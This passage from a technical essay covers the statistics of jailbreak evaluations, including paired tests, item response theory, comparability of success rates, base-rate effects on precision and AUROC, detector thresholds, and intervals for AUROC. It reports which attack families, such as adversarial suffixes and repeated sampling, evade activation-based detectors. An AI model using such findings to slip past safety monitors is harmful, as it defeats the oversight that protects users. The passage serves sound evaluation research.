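The totals are the same in every row, but the difference is significant only in the last two. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example in which two methods attempt 20 problems and their disagreements also split 8 to 1. The 11 problems on which the methods agree do not affect the p-value.

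Pairing the results by prompt may also change the conclusion on XSTest. The estimated counts imply that o1 got 18 prompts wrong and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28. If the models had no errors in common, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.18. If Claude also got wrong all 18 prompts that o1 did, the p-value would be 0.002. The difference is significant if they share at least 13 errors, but the totals alone don't show whether they do.

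A larger example comes from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much of a model's refusal rate is due to its guardrail. It compares two variants of each test on the same 100 prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one attack, 52 attempts succeeded with the first variant and 28 with the second. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.000003, while an unpaired test on the same totals would give about 0.0005. Under another attack, the same model had no successes with either variant, so the paired test had no differing pairs to use.

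With few differing pairs, the evaluator should use the exact binomial version of the test. A common approximation compares (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) with a chi-squared distribution, where b and c are the two counts of differing pairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this approximation on 1,445 prompts. For counts of 12 and 5, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.09, while the exact test gives 0.14.

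Pairing helps only if the same requests tend to succeed against both models. If A's and B's weaknesses were unrelated, the expected overlap between 12 and 5 successes among 5,000 requests would be about 0.01 requests, and the paired test would be no more powerful than the unpaired one. Randomness in the responses also affects which requests succeed against only one model. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, cites earlier work showing that evaluators need several runs to measure this variation.

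### Requests that every model refuses

At most 17 of the 5,000 requests can help separate A from B, because both models refused all the others. Psychometricians, who design and analyse tests of human abilities, have the same problem with exam questions that everyone answers correctly. Their term for how well a question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones is item discrimination. In a jailbreak evaluation, the items are requests and the candidates are models, so a request's item discrimination is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

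Item response theory estimates this property from a table of results for many models and requests. Its two-parameter version gives the probability of a safe response as:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's underlying tendency to respond safely. A request's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which safe and unsafe responses are equally likely, and its discrimination, a, determines how quickly the probability changes around that point. If P is the probability of an unsafe response, the information one response provides about θ is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. A request with a 0.24% chance of an unsafe response provides about one hundredth as much information as an equally discriminating request with a 50% chance.

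Two groups applied this theory to safety benchmarks in 2026. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks. They removed unanswered requests and those on which the models did not differ, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Most requests therefore separated at least some of the models, but the models varied widely and included small open-weight ones. A request that separates a weak model from a strong one may not help an evaluator compare two strong ones.

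Safer models have similar scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 items in one benchmark. Their estimates of ability (θ) for those models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which they present as a finer ranking than the raw scores allow. But a wide range doesn't make each estimate precise. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one, a difference already clear from the raw counts. If two models gave one and three unsafe responses, any gap between their estimated abilities would still be based on four unsafe responses.

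Estimates of item discrimination can also be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their model separately to two halves of the group. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating requests in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised the figure to 68%. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters describe a request only in relation to the models tested, so a request that every current model refuses could still separate future ones.

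### Unstable rankings and exaggerated differences

Ranking many models multiplies the number of comparisons. Suppose an evaluator makes 5,000 attempts against each of ten models that all have a true success rate of 0.24%. On average, the model with the most successes will have about 18 and the model with the fewest about 7. The first would look two and a half times as vulnerable as the second, and a test comparing only these two counts would give a p-value of 0.04.

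Ten models give 45 pairwise comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* corrects for this number with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0011. For McNemar's test to reach the usual threshold, two models must differ on at least six requests, all favouring the same model. The corrected threshold requires at least 11 such requests, and many pairs of well-defended models will not have that many.

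Attack rankings have a similar problem with ties. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranked nine attacks under two definitions of risk, for each combination of 100 harmful behaviours and 20 data splits. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed, leaving out cases where either ranking had all nine attacks tied. For the model Qwen 3.8, only 1,243 of the 2,000 cases remained.

Large differences are more stable. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while several in the middle changed order. The study used one fixed response per request, so it did not measure the chance variation that new responses would add.

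Low power also makes statistically significant differences more likely to exaggerate the true effect or reverse its direction, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* warns. In a low-power example from *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), significant estimates were on average five times the true effect, and 6% had the wrong sign.

In the running example, with 17 successes in total, a split must be at least 13 to 4 to be significant. That is a ratio of 3.25, even if A's true rate is only 2.4 times B's. If the evaluator repeated both sets of 5,000 attempts many times at true rates of 0.24% for A and 0.10% for B, the average gap among the significant results would be about 11.5 successes, although the true expected gap is 7. A developer who publishes only significant improvements will therefore tend to overstate them.

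### Whether two success rates measure the same thing

All of these tests assume that the two rates estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this condition conceptual coherence and argue that published comparisons often fail it. What an ASR estimates depends on the whole evaluation procedure, including the rule for combining repeated attempts. If two ASRs come from different procedures, a statistically significant difference between them may not show which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

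Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues that reported an ASR of 89% for a method based on repeated sampling and 31% for an optimisation-based attack on the same model. The first method generated 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The second method generated one response from its final prompt. If every response had an independent 0.24% chance of success, as in the running example, at least one of 392 would succeed for 61% of requests. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better for a given number of responses.

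Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study with 49 sampling settings, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses was higher under settings that made responses more varied. As with the 12 successes in the running example, the same share of successful responses gives a higher ASR per request when the successes are spread over more requests.

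Repeated sampling can therefore rival more elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified request and obtained an ASR of 83% on a version of Llama 2. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are good reason to require a new attack to beat plain repetition with the same number of responses.

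Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR accurately measures what it is supposed to estimate. This condition can fail when requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in Chu and colleagues' set. They judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that answers more of these requests may be more helpful without being less safe. Judges can also make more errors on one model than on another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), for instance, reports four false positives among 87 harmless responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and none among 100 from Opus 4.7.

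### What a larger sample can repair

Beyer and colleagues' first recommendation is larger, high-quality benchmarks, and the power calculations support it. A comparison of 12 successes against 5 is inconclusive even when it is perfectly matched, and better definitions won't change that. Kaur accepts Chouldechova and colleagues' criticisms but objects that they are qualitative and leave out how much evidence is missing and when more data would supply it.

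However, more data can make a mismatched comparison more misleading. Suppose two models each have a 0.1% chance of giving a harmful response on each try, but the evaluator allows two tries per request against A and one against B. With 5,000 requests, the expected counts are about 10 and 5, and the p-value is 0.30. With 50,000, they are about 100 and 50, and the p-value is below 0.0001, even though the difference comes entirely from the extra try against A.

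Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in the other half of the o1 comparison. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge's labels gave o1 a significant advantage over Claude 3.5 Sonnet (p ≈ 0.004). With the human-checked results from the same study, the models' safe-response rates were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to 0.38. Adding requests without changing the judge would have made the first result look more certain.

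Larger samples also require much more computation. Beyer and colleagues note that one standard optimisation attack, at its default settings, runs the target model 256,000 times for each request. At that rate, 3,679 requests would take more than 900 million runs for each model. They acknowledge that small data sets let researchers with limited resources test ideas quickly, and that 50 requests can be enough when an effect is large. Fifty requests are enough to test a new attack that succeeds almost every time, but too few to tell apart two models that both refuse almost everything.

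Matching the quantities should come first, because it determines what the additional attempts will measure. The ASR can be the success rate for one attempt or for many, as long as both sides get the same number of attempts. Real attackers can try again, and *The Great Pretender* cites an argument that the rate over many attempts reflects operational risk better than the rate for one. If attempts differ greatly in the resources they need, Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing the total resources instead, or fixing the success rate and comparing the resources each attack uses to reach it.

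Evaluators can rarely correct a mismatch afterwards unless they kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing logs lacked the detail needed to recalculate the rates. A log that links every response to its request, settings and label would let others compute the ASR for one attempt or for several, and count the differing pairs that McNemar's test requires.

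## Which measures of discrimination depend on the base rate

Once every attempt has a label, an evaluator can test whether a score, such as an activation probe's output, ranks the successes above the refusals. A good score would let the evaluator read a few hundred responses instead of 5,000. But many common measures of a score's quality depend on how rare successes are, so the same score can look excellent on one data set and almost worthless on another.

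### One score at two base rates

To use a score, the evaluator sets a threshold and flags every attempt above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successes flagged, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of refusals flagged. Suppose a threshold has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05. A confusion matrix gives the expected counts for the running example, rounded to whole attempts:

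| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Refusals | 249 | 4,739 | 4,988 |

Precision is the share of flagged attempts that are successes. With unrounded counts, it is 9.6 ÷ (9.6 + 249.4), or 3.7%, which means about 26 false alarms for every success flagged. If the 5,000 attempts had been split evenly between successes and refusals, the same threshold would have flagged 2,000 successes and 125 refusals, and precision would have been 94%.

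The difference is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged attempt is a success = (successes ÷ refusals) × (TPR ÷ FPR)

The second factor is 16 in both cases. With balanced classes the first factor is 1, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of a success. In the running example the first factor is 1/416, so the odds are 26 to 1 against. An evaluator who discarded refusals until the classes balanced would report 94% precision for a score that, on the full data, produces 26 false alarms for each success it flags.

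A precision of 3.7% can still be useful. Reading the 259 flagged responses would turn up about 10 of the 12 successes, while reading 259 responses at random would turn up fewer than one on average. Having 26 false alarms per success may be acceptable if someone only has to read each flagged response, but not if each flag sets off a long investigation.

Other measures that use a single threshold also change with the base rate:

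| Measure | 2,500 successes in 5,000 | 12 successes in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 94% | 3.7% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of always predicting refusal | 50% | 99.76% |

Accuracy is the share of all attempts that the threshold classifies correctly. It rises in the running example because 95% of refusals fall below the threshold and nearly every attempt is a refusal. A rule that always predicts refusal is 99.76% accurate, even though it misses every success.

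F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, 2 × precision × TPR ÷ (precision + TPR). Its value for a useless rule also changes with the base rate. Flagging every attempt gives an F1 of 0.67 with balanced classes and 0.005 in the running example, so a reader needs the base rate to interpret any F1. The Matthews coefficient, the correlation between the flags and the true labels, uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, but it also falls with the base rate.

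*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should have its best expected value when a model reports the correct probabilities, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that met neither.

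### Correlation falls even when the separation is the same

Researchers sometimes report the correlation between a score and the outcome, with successes coded as 1 and refusals as 0. Suppose the score has the same standard deviation in both groups and the two means are d standard deviations apart. If p is the base rate, the covariance between score and outcome is p(1 − p)d. The variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), and the variance of the score is 1 + p(1 − p)d². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives:

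r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (p(1 − p)))

When the class means are one standard deviation apart, the correlation is 0.45 if the classes are balanced and 0.05 if the base rate is 0.24%. The share of variance that the score explains is the square of the correlation, so it drops from 20% to 0.24%. To reach a correlation of 0.45 in the running example, the means would have to be about ten standard deviations apart, which would leave practically no overlap between the classes.

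This makes it risky to compare correlations across evaluations. At the 8.75% success rate of Franco's tree search against Fable 5.1, a separation of one standard deviation would give a correlation of 0.27, more than five times the correlation in the running example. A researcher who saw only these correlations could wrongly conclude that the probe worked much better on one model than on the other.

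### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a positive result by the test's accuracy and overlook how rare the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a patient who tests positive on a 99% accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The patient has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the people who have the disease.

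Axelsson applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. Cutting the TPR from 100% to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 instead would lower it to about 2%. When positives are this rare, a developer gains far more precision by reducing false alarms than by catching more intrusions.

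The required precision depends on the people who respond to the alarms. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He based this on research in power stations and other industrial plants, because he knew of no experiments on intrusion detection.

The same fallacy can make negative results look more informative than they are, because a result of "no alarm" is nearly always correct when positives are rare. In the running example, 99.95% of the unflagged attempts are refusals, but so are 99.76% of all attempts.

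### What stays the same when only the base rate changes

TPR is computed only from the successes and FPR only from the refusals, so neither depends on the base rate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on it either, because the curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a random success scores higher than a random refusal, with ties counting as one half. At any base rate, an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

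Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated classifier scores by drawing 10,000 cases at a time from fixed distributions for positives and negatives. They varied the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical AUROC of each simulated classifier was the same at every ratio. Having few positives still makes any one estimate of AUROC less precise, but does not bias it.

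The result holds only if the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.76 on the running example, the value for two normal distributions one standard deviation apart. The evaluator then adds 5,000 requests that the provider blocked, all with empty responses that score below every success. The base rate halves to 0.12%, and AUROC rises to 0.88 because about half of all comparisons now pair a success with an empty response. FPR halves at any threshold above the scores of the empty responses. Precision at those thresholds does not change, because no empty response is flagged. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in real antibody data. AUROC stayed constant when they added random negatives but rose when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative.

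An AUROC from a data set full of empty responses may therefore be a poor measure of how well a score separates successes from evasive or partly useful answers. The style of the refusals matters too. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, Luo and Gowda (2026) trained a detector on the words in models' responses. The detector associated phrases such as "here are" with successful jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged a refusal that listed sources of help. If a developer trained a model to refuse this way, the detector's FPR would probably rise even if the model refused the same requests.

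The base rate and the mix of cases often change together. New safeguards reduce the number of successes but are unlikely to stop every kind of attack equally well. A score that ranked the old successes highly might rank the remaining ones poorly. AUROC would then fall because of the change in mix rather than the lower base rate.

### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR) at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is about equal to the base rate for a random score. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, and one threshold gives a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05, the AUROC is 0.96. The AUPRC is then also 0.96 in a large balanced sample, but only about 0.27 at a base rate of 0.24%.

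The argument for AUPRC is based on its sensitivity to the base rate. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, only one of which was good at placing positives near the top of the ranking. The classifiers' precision-recall curves were clearly different. At one threshold, the weaker classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives, with 160 false alarms when there were 1,000 negatives and 1,600 when there were 10,000. Precision fell from about 75% to 25%, but the point on the ROC curve did not move. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued that readers who see only that point can easily overestimate how reliable the classifier's predictions are.

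They also found that the choice of measure could change which tool ranked first. On a genetic data set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, the tool RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, but an AUROC of 0.772. A random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.008, so both tools were better than chance, but neither would have produced a mostly correct list of genes.

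McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common conclusion that AUPRC is the better measure whenever classes are imbalanced. They showed that the two measures differ mainly in how they weight mistakes. If we set the threshold at the score of each success in turn, AUROC is one minus the average FPR, and AUPRC is the average precision. Each refusal above the threshold raises the FPR by the same amount. Precision is the share of flagged attempts that are successes, so one misplaced refusal lowers it much more when only a few attempts are flagged.

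Suppose that in the running example a refusal ranks first and a success second. Swapping them raises the precision at that success from 1/2 to 1, which adds 0.042 to AUPRC when averaged over the 12 successes. If the tenth success is instead in position 260, directly below a refusal, swapping those two adds only about 0.000012. Each swap adds the same amount to AUROC, about 0.000017, because each corrects the order of one of the 59,856 pairs of a success and a refusal.

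McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure by how the score will be used, regardless of the imbalance. They prefer AUROC for general comparisons with no specified use, and for screening tasks where missing a positive is very harmful. AUPRC suits cases where false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring items matter, such as choosing a few molecules for laboratory tests.

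They also warn that when positives are much more common in one subgroup than in another, choosing models by AUPRC tends to favour improvements in the first. They proved this under restrictive assumptions and reproduced it in simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%. On real data the effect was mild, and clearer where the base rates differed more. In a jailbreak evaluation, the subgroups could be types of attack. A developer who chose a probe by AUPRC might get one that ranks the common type of success well and the rare type badly, even though the rare type may be the one the developer understands least.

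The preference for AUPRC often rests on weak citations. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

Richardson and colleagues object to AUPRC mainly because it makes results from different data sets hard to compare. They tried subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, dividing by it, and rescaling the result, but the adjusted scores still depended on the base rate because its effect differs from one classifier to another.

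In Luo and Gowda's jailbreak study, a detector had an AUROC of 0.702 and an AUPRC of 0.180 on responses from distilgpt2, a small model with weak safeguards. On Gemma, which had stronger safeguards, its AUROC was 0.670 and its AUPRC was 0.051. They took the low AUPRC as a sign that the detector performs poorly when harmful responses are rare. But only four of the Gemma cases, or about 2%, were successes, which implies about 200 cases. If the distilgpt2 test was the same size, its 16 successes made up about 8%. Both AUPRCs would then be between two and three times the value for a random score. Much of the drop in AUPRC may therefore come from the lower base rate, although four successes, labelled by simple rules, are too few to show whether the detector itself got worse.

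The two sides agree on the arithmetic but want different things from a measure. Saito and Rehmsmeier want it to show how reliable the flags will be on imbalanced data, which requires the base rate. Richardson and colleagues want it to describe the classifier regardless of the data set's class ratio. An evaluator who wants to search the 5,000 attempts for successes needs the kind of measure Saito and Rehmsmeier favor. One who wants to know whether a probe works equally well on two models with different success rates should check that the models' refusals are similar, then start with AUROC.

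### Which question each measure answers

Richardson and colleagues also propose a compromise, the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the ROC curve below a chosen FPR. It distinguished the two classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated, and it stayed constant when the base rate changed. They used an FPR limit of 10%, following the practice in their field.

That 10% limit is too high for the running example, where it would allow 499 false alarms for 12 successes. It is also too high for one of their own illustrations, in which a researcher can test only 100 of 100,000 antibodies. The limit would cover thousands of candidates that the researcher could not test. Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUROC for a related reason. They see no basis in decision theory for fixing a tolerable FPR in advance, because it depends on the base rate, the TPR and how serious each kind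 of error is.

For medical models, they recommend AUROC, a check on whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, a measure of practical benefit, and a plot of the predictions for each outcome. AUROC cannot replace the check on probabilities because it uses only the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged but make a high-risk patient appear safe.

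The table pairs each measure of a score for jailbreak attempts with the question it is used to answer. The last column applies when the base rate changes but the kinds of successes and refusals stay the same.

| Measure | Question | Does it change with the base rate alone? |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | What share of successes does the threshold flag? | No |
| FPR | What share of refusals does it flag? | No |
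| AUROC | How often does a random success outrank a random refusal? | No |
| Partial AUROC | How good is the ranking while FPR stays below a limit? | No |
| Precision | What share of flagged attempts are successes? | Yes |
| AUPRC | What is the average precision over thresholds set at each success? | Yes |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR at one threshold? | Yes |
| Accuracy | What share of all attempts does the threshold classify correctly? | Usually |
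| Correlation | How closely does the score follow the outcome in a straight line? | Yes |

A report that gives TPR and FPR at a stated threshold lets readers calculate precision for any base rate they expect. They cannot do that from AUROC, AUPRC or F1 alone.

### Thresholds with few false alarms

With 4,988 refusals, each percentage point of FPR adds about 50 false alarms. Precision therefore improves quickly as the threshold rises, but the evaluator finds fewer successes. If the scores are normal with equal spread, as in the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.96, the expected results are:

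| FPR | TPR | Successes flagged | Refusals flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 9.6 | 249 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 56% | 6.8 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 3.3 | 5 | 40% |

Real scores can lose far more of their TPR at low FPRs. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that identify jailbreak prompts from a model's internal activity, such as its activations or gradients. It also tested a simpler baseline that uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The tests covered four open-weight models and twelve families of attack.

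Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold from a sample of harmless prompts. For a 5% FPR, the threshold is the score that only 5% of those prompts exceed. When they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, the FPR on real users' prompts was higher than intended because the real prompts scored higher than the curated ones. For a detector called MTK, the FPR on prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models. They calculated that a sample of 200 could by chance produce an FPR of up to about 9%, so the small sample does not explain the gap.

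Resetting the thresholds with real users' prompts brought the FPR close to 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Llama 2, the average TPR of an activation probe fell from 95% to 71%. The averages also hid large differences between attack families, as these results for MTK show:

| Attack family and model | AUROC | TPR at a nominal 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes, Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.002 |
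| Translation, Llama 2 | 0.902 | 0.034 |
| Evolved templates, Mistral | 0.925 | 0.108 |
| Adversarial suffixes, Llama 2 | 0.942 | 0.114 |
| Evolved templates, Llama 2 | 0.969 | 0.936 |

An AUROC of 0.918 means that attacks score above about 92% of harmless prompts on average. To be detected at a 5% FPR, an attack has to score above 95% of them. If all the attacks score just below that threshold, the detector misses every one but can still have a high AUROC. The maximum is one minus the FPR, which is 0.95 at a 5% FPR and 0.99 at 1%. If attack and harmless scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would give a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR, not 0.2%.

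When attack scores are bunched together like this, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the TPR. For the suffix attacks on Llama 2, the TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the actual FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Reporting the TPR at a single FPR could therefore also mislead, and a plot of the ROC curve at low FPRs would be more informative.

The activation probe on Llama 3 had the highest average TPR of any internal detector at a nominal 1% FPR, 0.416. MTK had a higher average AUROC on the same model, 0.962 against 0.938, but its TPR at that FPR was only 0.174. The perplexity baseline had an average AUROC of 0.595, not much better than chance, yet it caught every suffix attack on that model at the same nominal FPR. A developer who chose a single detector by AUROC would have passed over both the probe and a simple defence against suffix attacks.

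The mix of examples a detector learns from can matter as much as its design. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix attacks, MTK's TPR for those attacks on Llama 3 rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while its average TPR for the other eleven attack families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same change made detection worse for the suffix attacks and much worse for the other families.

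Low FPRs are also hard to measure. Tehabsim and colleagues checked most of the thresholds on 500 harmless prompts, where an FPR of 1% means five false alarms. The probe on Llama 3 flagged two of the 500, an FPR of 0.4% with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.05% to 1.4%. A developer who needs an FPR of 0.1% has to test many thousands of harmless prompts to confirm it.

Even at a 1% FPR, most alarms in ordinary traffic would be false. If one query in 2,000 were an attack, roughly the share that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged, a detector with a TPR of 0.416 and an FPR of 1% would correctly flag about 208 attacks in a million queries and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, a precision of about 2%. At MTK's highest FPR of 27.2%, there would be about 272,000 false alarms.

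In these tests, attack prompts are the positive class and harmless prompts are the negative class. Tehabsim and colleagues did not measure how well the detectors separate successful attacks from failed ones, and they state that their TPRs describe detected prompts, not prevented harm. MTK's average TPR on Llama 2 was 57% at the recalibrated 5% threshold. If it flagged 57% of both the successes and the refusals in the running example's 5,000 attempts, it would flag about 7 successes and 2,843 refusals. Its precision for finding successes would be 0.24%, the same as choosing attempts at random.

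## Scoring successes against refusals when successes are few

AUROC stays the same when only the base rate changes, but an evaluator has to estimate AUROC from the successes the evaluation produced. Twelve successes give a rough estimate, however many refusals come with them. Twelve successes are also a poor basis for training a probe, because a probe with thousands of input features can fit 12 cases perfectly by chance.

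### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of AUROC. For a true AUROC of A, with n_s successes and n_r refusals, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_s − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n_s × n_r)

Q₁ is the probability that two random successes both outrank one random refusal, and Q₂ is the probability that one random success outranks two random refusals. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. Hanley and McNeil found that the type of distribution makes little difference to the standard error, so they used the expressions for exponential distributions, which are simple and slightly cautious:

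Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

If A is 0.80, then Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.640. For the running example, the numerator is 0.16 + 11 × 0.0267 + 4,987 × 0.0711, or about 355. Dividing by the 59,856 success–refusal pairs gives 0.0059, and the square root is 0.077. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes.

| Successes | Refusals | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
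|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.093 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 12 | 120 | 0.079 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 488 | 0.077 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 4,988 | 0.077 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 120 | 4,880 | 0.024 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Beyond about 120 refusals, adding more hardly changes the standard error, while ten times as many successes cut it by more than two thirds. This is because AUROC is the average share of refusals that each success outranks. With thousands of refusals, the evaluator knows each share almost exactly, but 12 shares are still a small sample. At an AUROC of 0.80, the shares have a standard deviation of √(Q₂ − A²), or about 0.27, and dividing that by √12 gives the same standard error as before, 0.077. If one success dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUROC would fall by 1/12, or about 0.083.

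Comparing two scores takes many more successes. Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 110 positives and 110 negatives for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.90 with a one-sided test. By the same formula, a study with unlimited refusals would still need about 82 successes for each score. These figures assume that each score is tested on a separate set of cases. Testing both scores on the same attempts usually takes fewer successes.

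Medical statisticians also base sample size on the number of events rather than patients when they plan a test of an existing score. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* plots the interval around AUROC for samples with 25 to 1,000 events, and notes that earlier literature suggested 100. At an AUROC of 0.80, 100 successes would give a standard error of about 0.027. The running example has fewer than half as many successes as the 25 events in that study's smallest sample.

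### DeLong and bootstrap intervals

Most statistical software calculates the interval with DeLong's method, which needs no assumption about the distributions. The standard error combines the variation among the 12 shares with a similar term for the refusals, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This interval is identical to an older one based on the Mann-Whitney statistic, which Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) tested on simulated data in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*. With 20 cases in each group and a true AUROC of 0.9, the nominal 95% interval covered the true value 89% of the time.

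The interval fails partly because it is symmetric. Hanley and McNeil observed that estimates of AUROC near the maximum of 1 are skewed towards 0.5. An estimate of 0.90 from 12 successes would have a symmetric interval of about 0.78 to 1.02, which includes impossible values. Calculating the interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.71 to 0.97. In the simulations by Kottas and colleagues, this logit interval had coverage of 95% to 96% when the groups were the same size and slightly too little when one group was nine times as large as the other.

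Kottas and colleagues also proposed a simpler interval that uses only AUROC and the total number of cases. Its median coverage fell to 76% at a class ratio of one to nine. In the running example, it would treat the 5,000 attempts as if half were successes, so its standard error would be about a twelfth of the correct one.

To calculate a bootstrap interval for AUROC, the evaluator draws thousands of new data sets from the observed attempts, with replacement, calculates AUROC for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The method assumes that the observed successes are representative, because it can only reuse them. With 12 successes, a resample contains about eight different ones on average. If some kind of attack would produce low-scoring successes and none of the 12 is of that kind, no resample will include one.

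With very few successes, the bootstrap interval is also too narrow because its standard error is too small. The bootstrap standard error is about √((k − 1) ÷ k) times what it should be, where k is the number of successes. This makes it 4% too small for 12 successes and 18% too small for three. Three successes can also form only ten different resamples. If every success outranks every refusal, each resample has an AUROC of 1 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as the Wald interval does when there are no successes.

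Many evaluators resample successes and refusals separately, so that every resample has as many of each as the original data. This prevents resamples with no successes, which would otherwise be 5% of resamples if the data had three successes, but it doesn't fix the other problems. For an estimate from 12 successes, a logit interval is a safer default. If several successes come from the same request, a bootstrap over whole requests can serve as a check.

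### How a probe separates 12 successes by chance

These intervals apply to a score fixed before anyone saw the data. An evaluator who trains a new probe on the 12 successes has a further problem, because the probe has a weight for each activation in a layer, and many open-weight models have 3,000 to 4,000 or more activations per layer.

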